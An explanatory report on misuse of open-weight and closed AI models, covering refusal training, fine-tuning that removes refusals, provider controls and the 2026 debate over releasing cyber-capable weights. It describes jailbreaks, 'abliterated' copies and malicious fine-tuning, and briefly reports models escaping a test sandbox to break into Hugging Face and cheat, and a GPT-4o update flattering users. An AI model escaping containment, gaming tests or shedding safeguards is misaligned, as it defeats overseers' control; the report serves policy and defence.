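# Misuse of off-the-shelf and fine-tuned AI models, and what provider safeguards can prevent

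## Ways of getting a model, and the safeguards that come with each

Misusing an AI model means using it to cause harm on purpose. The concern is mostly about general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks with software tools. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone who wants to spread a disease, so developers add safeguards. They train the model to decline certain requests, screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, and in some cases check who the user is. Some of these safeguards come with every copy of the model, while others exist only on the servers of the company that runs it. A person who means harm may therefore face many safeguards or almost none, depending on how they got the model.

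### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called its weights. Training software adjusts the weights as it works through examples, and the result is a set of files that anyone with suitable computers can run. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, uses trillions of words and word fragments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

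Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It costs far less than pre-training because the weights already contain most of what the new task requires. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write up medical notes, or a law firm might fine-tune one to draft contracts. Someone could also fine-tune a model for a harmful task.

Developers themselves use fine-tuning to make a model fit for release. Straight after pre-training, a model will answer a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a recipe. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of good answers and on human ratings of its own answers until it declines certain kinds of request. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a safeguard, and train the model to resist them. This training requires specific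 examples of failure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so developers can train against a new jailbreak only after someone has found it, and attackers then find another.

After refusal training, a model still contains the knowledge it is trained to withhold. The tendency to refuse is itself a pattern that fine-tuning added to the weights, so further fine-tuning can remove it.

### Open-weight and closed models

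The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through the provider's product, such as a chatbot app, or through its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry describes a cybersecurity index on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the most capable open-weight model. OpenAI, whose best-known models are closed, also released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

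The common label "open source" is usually inaccurate for such models, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Bengio and colleagues set out a seven-step scale, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Apps, APIs and fine-tuning services fall in between. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also argue against simply dividing models into open and closed, but they stress that developers cannot recall weights after release. For misuse, the step from letting customers send requests to letting anyone download the weights is therefore the largest on the scale.

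### Off-the-shelf or modified, provider-run or self-run

People often contrast "closed models" with "fine-tuned open models". That contrast changes two things at once.

One distinction is whether anyone has altered the model. An off-the-shelf model is used as released, with no further training or editing of the weights. It can be closed or open-weight. Jailbreaking it or connecting it to a web browser or other software does not make it a modified model, because the weights stay the same.

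Ways of getting a model also differ in who runs it. Either a provider runs the model on its own servers and answers users' requests, or users run it themselves. Users who run a model themselves do not need to own the machine. Someone who loads downloaded weights onto a rented cloud server is in much the same position as someone with a computer at home, since the cloud company supplies the chips and does not ordinarily see the conversation.

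A model can be off-the-shelf or modified, and either its provider or the user can run it. All four combinations occur. A person who opens a chatbot app uses an unmodified model on a provider's servers. A person who downloads gpt-oss and runs it unchanged also has an off-the-shelf model, with its refusal training intact, but no provider oversees its use. A customer of a fine-tuning service has a modified model that the provider still runs and can monitor. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it has a modified model that nobody else oversees. If this last kind turned out to do the most harm, the cause might be the retraining, the lack of a provider, or both, and the remedies would differ. Weights that resist retraining would help if the retraining were the cause, but would do little if the cause were the lack of a provider.

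There are two kinds of modification. Refusal removal stops a model from declining requests but teaches it nothing new, so it only answers more of what it could already have answered. People share many such copies online, and those made with one common method are labeled "abliterated". Fine-tuning for a harmful task also tries to add skill, so the model may become able to do things it could not do before. Evaluators sometimes do this to find out how bad the worst case could be. OpenAI's researchers introduced the term "malicious fine-tuning" for it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, where they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

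### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to protect them. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines a misuse safeguard as a technical measure that a developer uses to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists four kinds that can protect a hosted model. Model-level safeguards, such as refusal training, are part of the model itself. System-level safeguards, such as real-time monitors, operate around the model while it runs. Access safeguards control who can use which version, and maintenance safeguards are repairs made after someone finds a weakness.

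Only model-level safeguards come with the weights, so they are *built-in safeguards*. The other three kinds are *provider controls* because they work only while a provider runs the model.

The two main built-in safeguards are refusal training and the filtering of training data. Filtering removes documents on dangerous subjects before pre-training, so that the model never learns them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into this, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, though they have published little about their methods. Filtering is hard because training text comes in many languages, automatic filters both miss dangerous text and remove harmless text, and whether a passage on virology is dangerous depends on who reads it and why. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,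 2026) adds that a developer may learn that the filter was poor only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, which comes out when the refusal training fails. If filtering has worked, the model lacks that knowledge, and anyone who wants to add it must find the missing material and train the model on it. A third technique, unlearning, falls between these two, since the developer lets the model learn everything and then trains it to suppress a chosen subject. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort it takes to undo any of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a developer can therefore only hope to make the job burdensome.

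When someone opens an account, the provider may check their identity, which banks call "know your customer". A rate limit caps how much one account can request in a given time. An input filter, usually a separate, smaller model, checks each request first and may block it, and an output filter does the same with the answer. The provider can also monitor many requests together for signs of harmful work, including work that a user has split into pieces that each seem innocent, and ban the account if it finds them.

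The remaining controls act on the model and the system around it. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can patch the system for every user at once, and it can also withdraw a model altogether. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. This was a malfunction rather than misuse, but a provider can withdraw a model in response to either. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company cannot recall and which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote.

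A provider can also set different controls for different users. Under trusted access, vetted users such as security researchers get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does. Government evaluators get similar access. For the tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute used OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, while the public gets those models with the safeguards on. How well guarded a closed model is therefore depends on which version a user can access.

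Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer detect misuse, update safeguards, control access or withdraw the model, as AISI's researchers note in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Some developers release a filter along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off, so it offers no protection against a determined person. AISI still considers such a filter useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and for companies that want a ready-made filter for their own products.

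### What still works on each route

People can get a model in eight main ways, and the safeguards that remain differ between them. The column on filtered training data applies only if the model's developer filtered it.

| Route of access | Refusal training | Filtered training data | Input and output filters, monitoring | Identity checks, rate limits, bans | Patches and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
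| Provider's product | Works | Works | Work | Work | Work |
| Provider's API | Works | Works | Work | Work on the paying customer, not always on the end user | Work |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | Customer's training can weaken it | Customer's training can fill the gaps | Work, and the provider can screen the training data too | Work | Work |
| Third-party host | Works if the host loads the original weights | Works if the host loads the original weights | Only if the host runs them | Only the host's own | Host can patch or drop its copy; other copies remain |
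| One's own hardware | Works until the user alters the weights | Works until the user trains on the missing material | None that the user cannot switch off | None | None; the user can ignore updates and keep the copy |
| Modified copy from a sharing site | Usually weak or gone | Works unless the modifier trained on the missing material | None that the user cannot switch off | At most the site's own rules for downloads | Site can delete the listing; existing copies remain |
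| Stolen credentials | Works | Works | Work | Apply to the wrong person until someone notices; then the provider can close the account | Work |
| Stolen weights | Works until the thief alters the weights | Works until the thief trains on the missing material | None | None | None |

A provider's API customer is often a company that has built its own app on the model. The provider can check that company and cut off its access, but may know nothing about the people who use the app. The provider's filters still run on every request.

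Users can change a closed model only through the provider's fine-tuning service. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect the training examples beforehand and filter the model's answers afterwards. Even so, Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers tampered with models through such services. AISI lists fine-tuning services and insider access among the forms of access that providers must also defend.

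Third-party hosts are companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. A host has the same technical means to filter, monitor and ban as the developer of a closed model, but it decides whether to use them. A customer banned by one host can go to another, or download the weights and run the model without a host. Self-hosting the largest models requires expensive machines, which will stop some people, honest and dishonest alike.

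On sharing sites such as Hugging Face, where developers and hobbyists publish models, one person can upload a model with its refusals removed, and others can download it instead of modifying one themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The sites can delete copies that break their rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, deletion is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

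Someone who steals a password or an API key gets only the victim's access. The provider's refusals, filters and monitoring still apply, although the records attribute the activity to the victim. The theft is worse if the victim had trusted access, because the thief then gets the looser controls that come with it. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model, however, permanently escapes every provider control. Bengio and colleagues compare the result to an open release, but of a model that is on average more capable than those released openly. The stolen model may also have weaker safeguards in its weights, since a developer that expected to keep it on its own servers had less reason to make them resistant to tampering. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the best-resourced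 attackers.

### Four kinds of misuse

Intent separates misuse from malfunction. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity breaks the provider's rules, but misuses the model in this sense only if they intend to do harm with the answer. Much of the worry is about four domains, which place different demands on safeguards.

A *cyberattack* is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, so a request to find a weakness in a program rarely shows what the person will do with it. Training data is also hard to filter for this reason, because a model trained without material on breaking into systems may be of little use in protecting them.

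A *biological weapon* is a pathogen or toxin released deliberately to cause disease or death. The main fear is that a model could give a novice the expert help they lack. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule this out in testing. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, covers chemical and biological misuse in one appendix and cyber misuse in another.

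*Sexual abuse imagery* covers sexual images of children and, more broadly, sexual images of adults made or spread without their consent. Image and video generators are the main tools. The output is itself the harm, without any further step, so a safeguard has to act before the image exists.

*Fraud* includes scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data) and impersonation with a fake voice or video. A fraudulent message often reads like an ordinary one, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has little to detect. A provider is more likely to notice a pattern across messages, such as one account producing thousands of similar ones.

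People did harm in each of these domains before general-purpose models existed, and they can still do it with search engines, ordinary software and older models. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

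## Four views on where the risk lies

People in the debate over published weights agree on most of the facts. Few dispute that a developer cannot recall the weights, or that someone who holds them can train the refusals away. But they hold four different views on how much marginal risk an open release adds and who can reduce it. Most of the statements below date from April to October 2026, and most are about cyberattacks because the events of those months involved cyberattacks.

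On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could write sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to get into a system) without human help. In July several OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on the test. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and let only selected security partners use it under tiered access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

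### Keep the most capable models behind provider controls

Anthropic makes the most developed case for this view. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that open-weight models become harder to control as they become more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. An irreversible mistake does little harm when the model is weak, but the developer of a strong model has to get the release decision right the first time.

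The case also depends on even a temporary delay being worth something. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, describes how the company acted on this. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos before long, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

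Fasano and colleagues think the head start is now over. In their tests, GLM-5.3 was also strong at building exploits, and simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but concede that defenders can use the same capabilities to secure their systems.

In software, an attacker and a defender with the same model are at least looking for the same flaws. Amodei doubts that biology works this way. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, published on 27 July 2026, he worries that a capable enough model could make it quick to weaponise a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years at best. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into use. He wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether he is right.

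Anthropic asks governments for narrower measures than its critics often suggest. Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wants governments to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states, stop "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on very large numbers of a rival model's answers), and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing requirement could still restrict open release a good deal, because the developer of a model that failed would presumably have to keep it behind an API or not offer it at all.

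Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds this view about cyber capabilities, but apparently about little else. In *The Defender's Window*, he writes that earlier in the year OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Other companies then released open-weight models that were only a few months behind. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He does not name it, but his link leads to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates his post to 17 August.

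Most of Brockman's post is practical advice to companies on securing their systems with AI, and it makes no general argument against open weights. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because models can learn to write much safer code and help prove mathematically that a program is secure. On 23 July he had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). He is best read as arguing that defenders should get the strongest cyber tools first.

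Papadatos, who works for the non-profit SaferAI and not for a company that sells closed models, also says that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his example of a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, changing its tactics in a week when a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. This is compatible with Brockman's optimism about the long run, because a hospital may eventually have much safer software and still be exposed for the year or two it takes to install it.

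All of this assumes that provider controls work well enough to be worth preserving. Both sides cite the July break-in, but it is poor evidence on that point. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody intended the attack, so the fact that the models were closed is weak evidence against keeping models closed. The incident is better evidence of how much harm such models could do if someone used them to attack deliberately.

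### Open release adds little risk and helps defenders

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued against restricting open models in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published the week Anthropic announced Mythos. He noted that people had described open weights as extremely dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of concern passed. He put the lag between closed and open models at 6 to 18 months and called it a "total blessing" because it gives people time to study each new capability while a useful open ecosystem develops behind the frontier.

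He also pointed out that an attacker needs more than the weights to use a model. They also need software that connects it to tools, and enough chips to run it. Lambert roughly guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and need about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, costing something like $10,000 a day. Many more people could download such a model than could afford to run it. He thought the best attackers would get better tools, but teenagers at home would not.

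GLM-5.3 has weakened that part of the argument. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess, and Lambert later wrote that it had reached the level of Mythos. The lag has also been at or below the short end of his range. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Lambert had warned readers not to rely on his size and price estimates, and he had expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in coding. Still, the argument now has to depend less on cost and delay and more on the benefit to defenders.

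The July break-in gave his side its best example of that benefit. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, because the analysis meant sending in real attack commands and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own hardware. With it, the company went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, adds that the company could be sure none of its sensitive data went to anyone else.

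Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence built against one attack will work against millions of others. Papadatos thinks this goes too far, according to The Next Web. One case can show that defenders sometimes have only open models available, but not how often that happens. A provider could meet the same need by approving incident responders in advance for a less restricted closed model. In a post, Brockman urges security teams to arrange this. Advance approval would not help a company unwilling to send its data out.

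Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, has more general reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 1 July 2026), he notes that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more chips. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He suspects that defenders also gain more from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional means, whereas defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. He adds that attackers have been able to use AI to trick people for several years and have not transformed their operations with it.

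Saxe concludes that providers should make their best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, and that American labs should also release open weights more aggressively. But he concedes that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and fine-tune it for offence, which can make it more useful to them than a closed model. His argument therefore depends on defenders adopting AI widely and fast. Such adoption is plausible for a large software company but much less so for the hospital in Papadatos's example.

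The best-known statement of this view is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted on 24 July 2026. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which began in the 1980s, when the prevailing belief was that software would advance only under tight company control. Most of the internet now runs on open-source software. Fortune reported that when Huang shared the letter, he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". The signatories ask the US government to avoid premature restrictions. Their letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

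As with open-source software, many people can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. But when programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, users install the new version because they want the protection. A misuser has no reason to install a model with better safeguards and can keep using the old one. Nvidia acknowledges that people can weaken the safeguards of open models and use the models for cyberattacks, but says such risks "are not unique to open systems", Axios reported.

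*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) supports this side for another reason, arguing that restricting distribution does not address the weakness in fine-tuning itself. Closed models with fine-tuning services share this weakness to some extent. But their providers can monitor how customers use those services, so restriction may reduce the risk even if it leaves the cause in place. The paper's argument supports research on tamper-resistant weights at least as well as it supports open release.

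Some people favour open models without claiming that the added risk is small, so their arguments could persuade even someone who fully accepts Anthropic's estimate of the danger. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review reporting. Lambert made a similar point in April, when only Anthropic and a few partners could use Mythos. He did not think the world could rely for long on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. He added that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them, because another country would build them.

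### Lambert's claim that an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

Lambert's boldest claim was that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April 2026. He thought such a leak would have been bad for society and expected a clear increase in security incidents, but he pictured existing trends accelerating rather than the level of risk changing suddenly. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates his post to 6 October 2026, a little over a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

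He cited GLM-5.3 as evidence. By his reading, it had reached the capability that made Mythos alarming and anyone could download it, yet there was little public sign that much had changed. He added that people who feared open weights had in effect made a testable prediction that current open models would cripple computer infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. He said these people were "set up to be wrong".

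Later that month, a rush of disclosures that people called "Black October" revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind many websites. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He still holds that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. For instance, researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for the Firefox browser, but Lambert notes that an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

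Lambert did qualify the word "fine". He now writes that the whole industry will be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. "Fine" suits people who already expected a turbulent period, as he did, but understates the trouble for everyone else. He also gives more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. Lambert considers the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable.

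The revision doesn't fix a timing problem in the original comparison. GLM-5.3 became available nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and in that time defenders in Project Glasswing found thousands of flaws. If that head start helped, attackers with GLM-5.3 in September faced better-protected software than attackers with Mythos would have faced in April. Supporters of restricted release would therefore also have predicted a quiet September, so it cannot show that the restriction was unnecessary. It is evidence against the view that disaster would follow as soon as such a model became public.

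Lambert had never ruled out that some model would be too dangerous to release. In April he conceded that cyber misuse might be a threshold beyond which publishing weights becomes "morally grey", and he said open image generators had already crossed a first red line by making it easy to produce sexual deepfakes without consent. He wants fears about open models to stay specific, with better measurement of particular skills and, if necessary, regulation aimed at those skills. Amodei asks for a requirement to test dangerous capabilities before release, which would fit Lambert's approach quite well.

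### Build safeguards into the weights and test the worst case first

Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, calls powerful open-weight models "wonderful, terrible and inevitable" in the subtitle of his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. If such models are coming anyway, arguing about whether to allow them achieves little, and it is more useful to make them safer. In the talk, he calls this the most important area in which to apply research on AI safeguards. For downloaded copies, that work has to focus on the weights.

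The argument is then about how hard a safeguard is to undo, since Casper and his co-authors concede that it can be undone. If undoing it takes expertise, scarce data and weeks on expensive chips, most people who might misuse the model will not manage it. Filtering the training data looks attractive because it should take more work to undo than refusal training.

The other half of the proposal is to test what a model could become. An ordinary safety test of an open-weight model measures the published version, with its refusals intact, but misusers may never run that version. Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss, is meant to test the versions they might run instead. If a developer does this before release and finds that even the worst version adds little to what existing models and tools allow, it can publish the weights with some confidence, and it matters much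 less whether the refusals survive. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, sides with Casper and his co-authors.

Many experts also favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates, according to the digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. A two-week restriction allows enough time to run tests and warn some software makers, but probably not enough for most of the world to install the fixes.

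The main weakness of this approach, which Casper himself acknowledges, is that current defences fail after only dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. That is very little training, since each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. The MIT Technology Review reporting also mentions a recent preprint that found no current method able to withstand every tampering attack. Built-in safeguards are still mostly a research goal, and anyone who releases a dangerous model in reliance on them is counting on research results that have not yet been achieved.

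Developers can do worst-case testing today, but if the result is bad, they must either withhold the weights, as Anthropic would have them do, or publish them knowing the danger. A good result can also go out of date, because evaluators test with the methods they know at the time, while the published weights stay available to people who will have better methods and software a year later. Worst-case testing also depends on developers being willing to do it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

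### Prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway

Tom Uren, whose cybersecurity newsletter appears on the law and security site Lawfare, thinks the debate over access to the strongest models is already out of date. He made this argument on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), responding to a warning about AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

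He argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in late January 2026. An independent evaluation found it competitive with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models from the previous two months on structured cybersecurity tasks, but not as good at finding and exploiting new flaws. Open models have improved since, and expert users already work faster with them, though nobody can simply tell one to carry out a whole hacking campaign.

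Uren also doubts that safeguards on closed models can separate attackers from defenders. He describes a modestly skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the flags did not stop him. Uren argues that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look identical without knowledge of the user's intent, though he does not conclude that safeguards are useless. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos on their desk. That would mean putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems.

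Saxe also sees the problem as urgent, but he is more hopeful about defence. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that criminals can now run capable hacking agents with no provider watching, and that this could change many parts of their business at once. He thinks the models anyone can already download matter more than the stronger ones companies hold back.

People who hold this view agree with Anthropic that nobody can recall published weights, but they reject its remedy because too many weights are already public. Uren admits that the alternative will be "a heavy lift". In his July article, he also concedes that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open models, and he expects such models to be capable of something like the Hugging Face break-in soon. He still opposes an outright ban on foreign open models because American companies have good reasons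 to use them.

Other reporting in the same article weakens his claim that the battle is unwinnable. Uren reports that Washington was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies over distillation and that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. He suspects that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases is ending. If the two governments can slow those releases, how widely the next generation of models spreads is partly a political choice, although copies of the current generation will remain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints.

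Delay is still useful even if capabilities are expected to spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months and treats that lead as time to warn people and prepare, though it discusses AI systems that turn against people, not misuse. Brockman's "defender's window" rests on the same idea. A six-month delay helps much more if organisations use it to prepare, so restricting the strongest models and strengthening defences can support each other.

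Uren's advice is also hard to apply outside cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can update human immune systems that way. This makes Amodei's worry about biology a more serious objection to this view than anything about GLM-5.3. Better-defended computers also don't prevent anyone from making sexual abuse imagery.

### Commercial interests

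Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a strong open model that costs less threatens that business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) says the company is heading towards a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, and was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter Huang promoted. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs, so the remark does not contradict Amodei's denial, but it is a reason to watch what companies do as well as what they publish.

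Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and it gains from having many customers rather than a few large labs. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the letter's 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Hugging Face, which signed, makes its business from hosting open models. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, although their main products are closed. They might have signed out of conviction, or to stay on good terms with the rest of the industry.

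Z.ai has its own reasons to publish weights. Its product director, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models", and the company also sells subscriptions and API access. Brockman's advice to defenders recommends OpenAI's security products, though he says competitors' tools would also work. Uren's newsletter carries sponsored interviews, and the June issue pointed readers to one about an OpenAI security project. Researchers who work on tamper resistance have a milder interest in more funding for their field. Every view has backers who would profit from it, so motive is a poor guide to which one is right.

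### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and the last question below is one of law and policy.

- What does fine-tuning add? If an attacker gains a lot of skill by training a model for a harmful task, tests of the released version understate the danger. If the main effect is to remove refusals, the capability of the original model matters more.
- What do provider controls achieve? Anthropic's case needs them to stop a good share of misuse without shutting out too many defenders. Uren's example of the hacker in Addis Ababa and Hugging Face's experience in July suggest that they can fail in both directions.
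- What survives when a model runs outside those controls? Released models still have their refusal training, and it is unclear how much that hinders someone who is determined to get past it.
- Can developers protect weights against tampering? Casper's approach depends on making removal much more expensive than it is now.
- How long does a lead last, and what do defenders get done in that time? A gap of four months and one of eighteen would justify quite different policies.
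- What do misusers actually use? Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid closed models because providers monitor them, yet the hacker in Uren's example used two.
- Who is responsible when someone modifies a model and does harm with it? The original developer, the person who altered the model, the site that hosts the copy and the user could each bear some of the blame. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

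## What fine-tuning adds to an unmodified model

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or add skill at a harmful task. If it mostly removes refusals, a developer can estimate the worst case with fairly little effort by testing the model with its refusals removed. If it adds a lot of skill, the developer has to train the model for the harmful task as an attacker might, which takes much more effort.

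### A simple model of the two effects

A harmful request has to get past two hurdles. The model has to comply, and its answer then has to be good enough to use:

usable harmful output = chance of complying × chance of succeeding once it complies

This formula adapts a measure from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) that multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its knowledge of the subject. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

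| Model (invented figures) | Chance of complying | Chance of succeeding once it complies | Usable harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Open model as released | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12% |
| Open model, refusals removed | 0.98 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Open model, refusals removed and trained for the task | 0.98 | 0.45 | 44% |

The closed model is the most capable of the four when it answers, but it refuses so often that only 3% of requests produce usable output. The open model is less capable but produces usable output for 12% of requests. Removing its refusals adds 27 percentage points, and training it for the task adds another 5. Training it without removing its refusals would raise the rate by only 1.5 points, to 13.5% (0.30 × 0.45), because extra skill doesn't help with requests the model declines.

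The closed model's figure is low only because of its safeguards. If they failed completely, its usable output would be 60%, more than any version of the open model could provide.

How much a misuser gains from each step depends on the unmodified model. Removing refusals can raise the compliance rate to 100% at most, so a model that complies 30% of the time can become at most 3.3 times as useful to a misuser, and one that complies 90% of the time at most 1.1 times as useful. Removing refusals matters most for a capable model that refuses nearly everything.

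Skill training matters most for a model that complies readily but does the task badly. Suppose a model never refuses but succeeds only 5% of the time, and skill training raises its success rate to 40%. Its usable output rises eightfold, whereas removing refusals would have added nothing.

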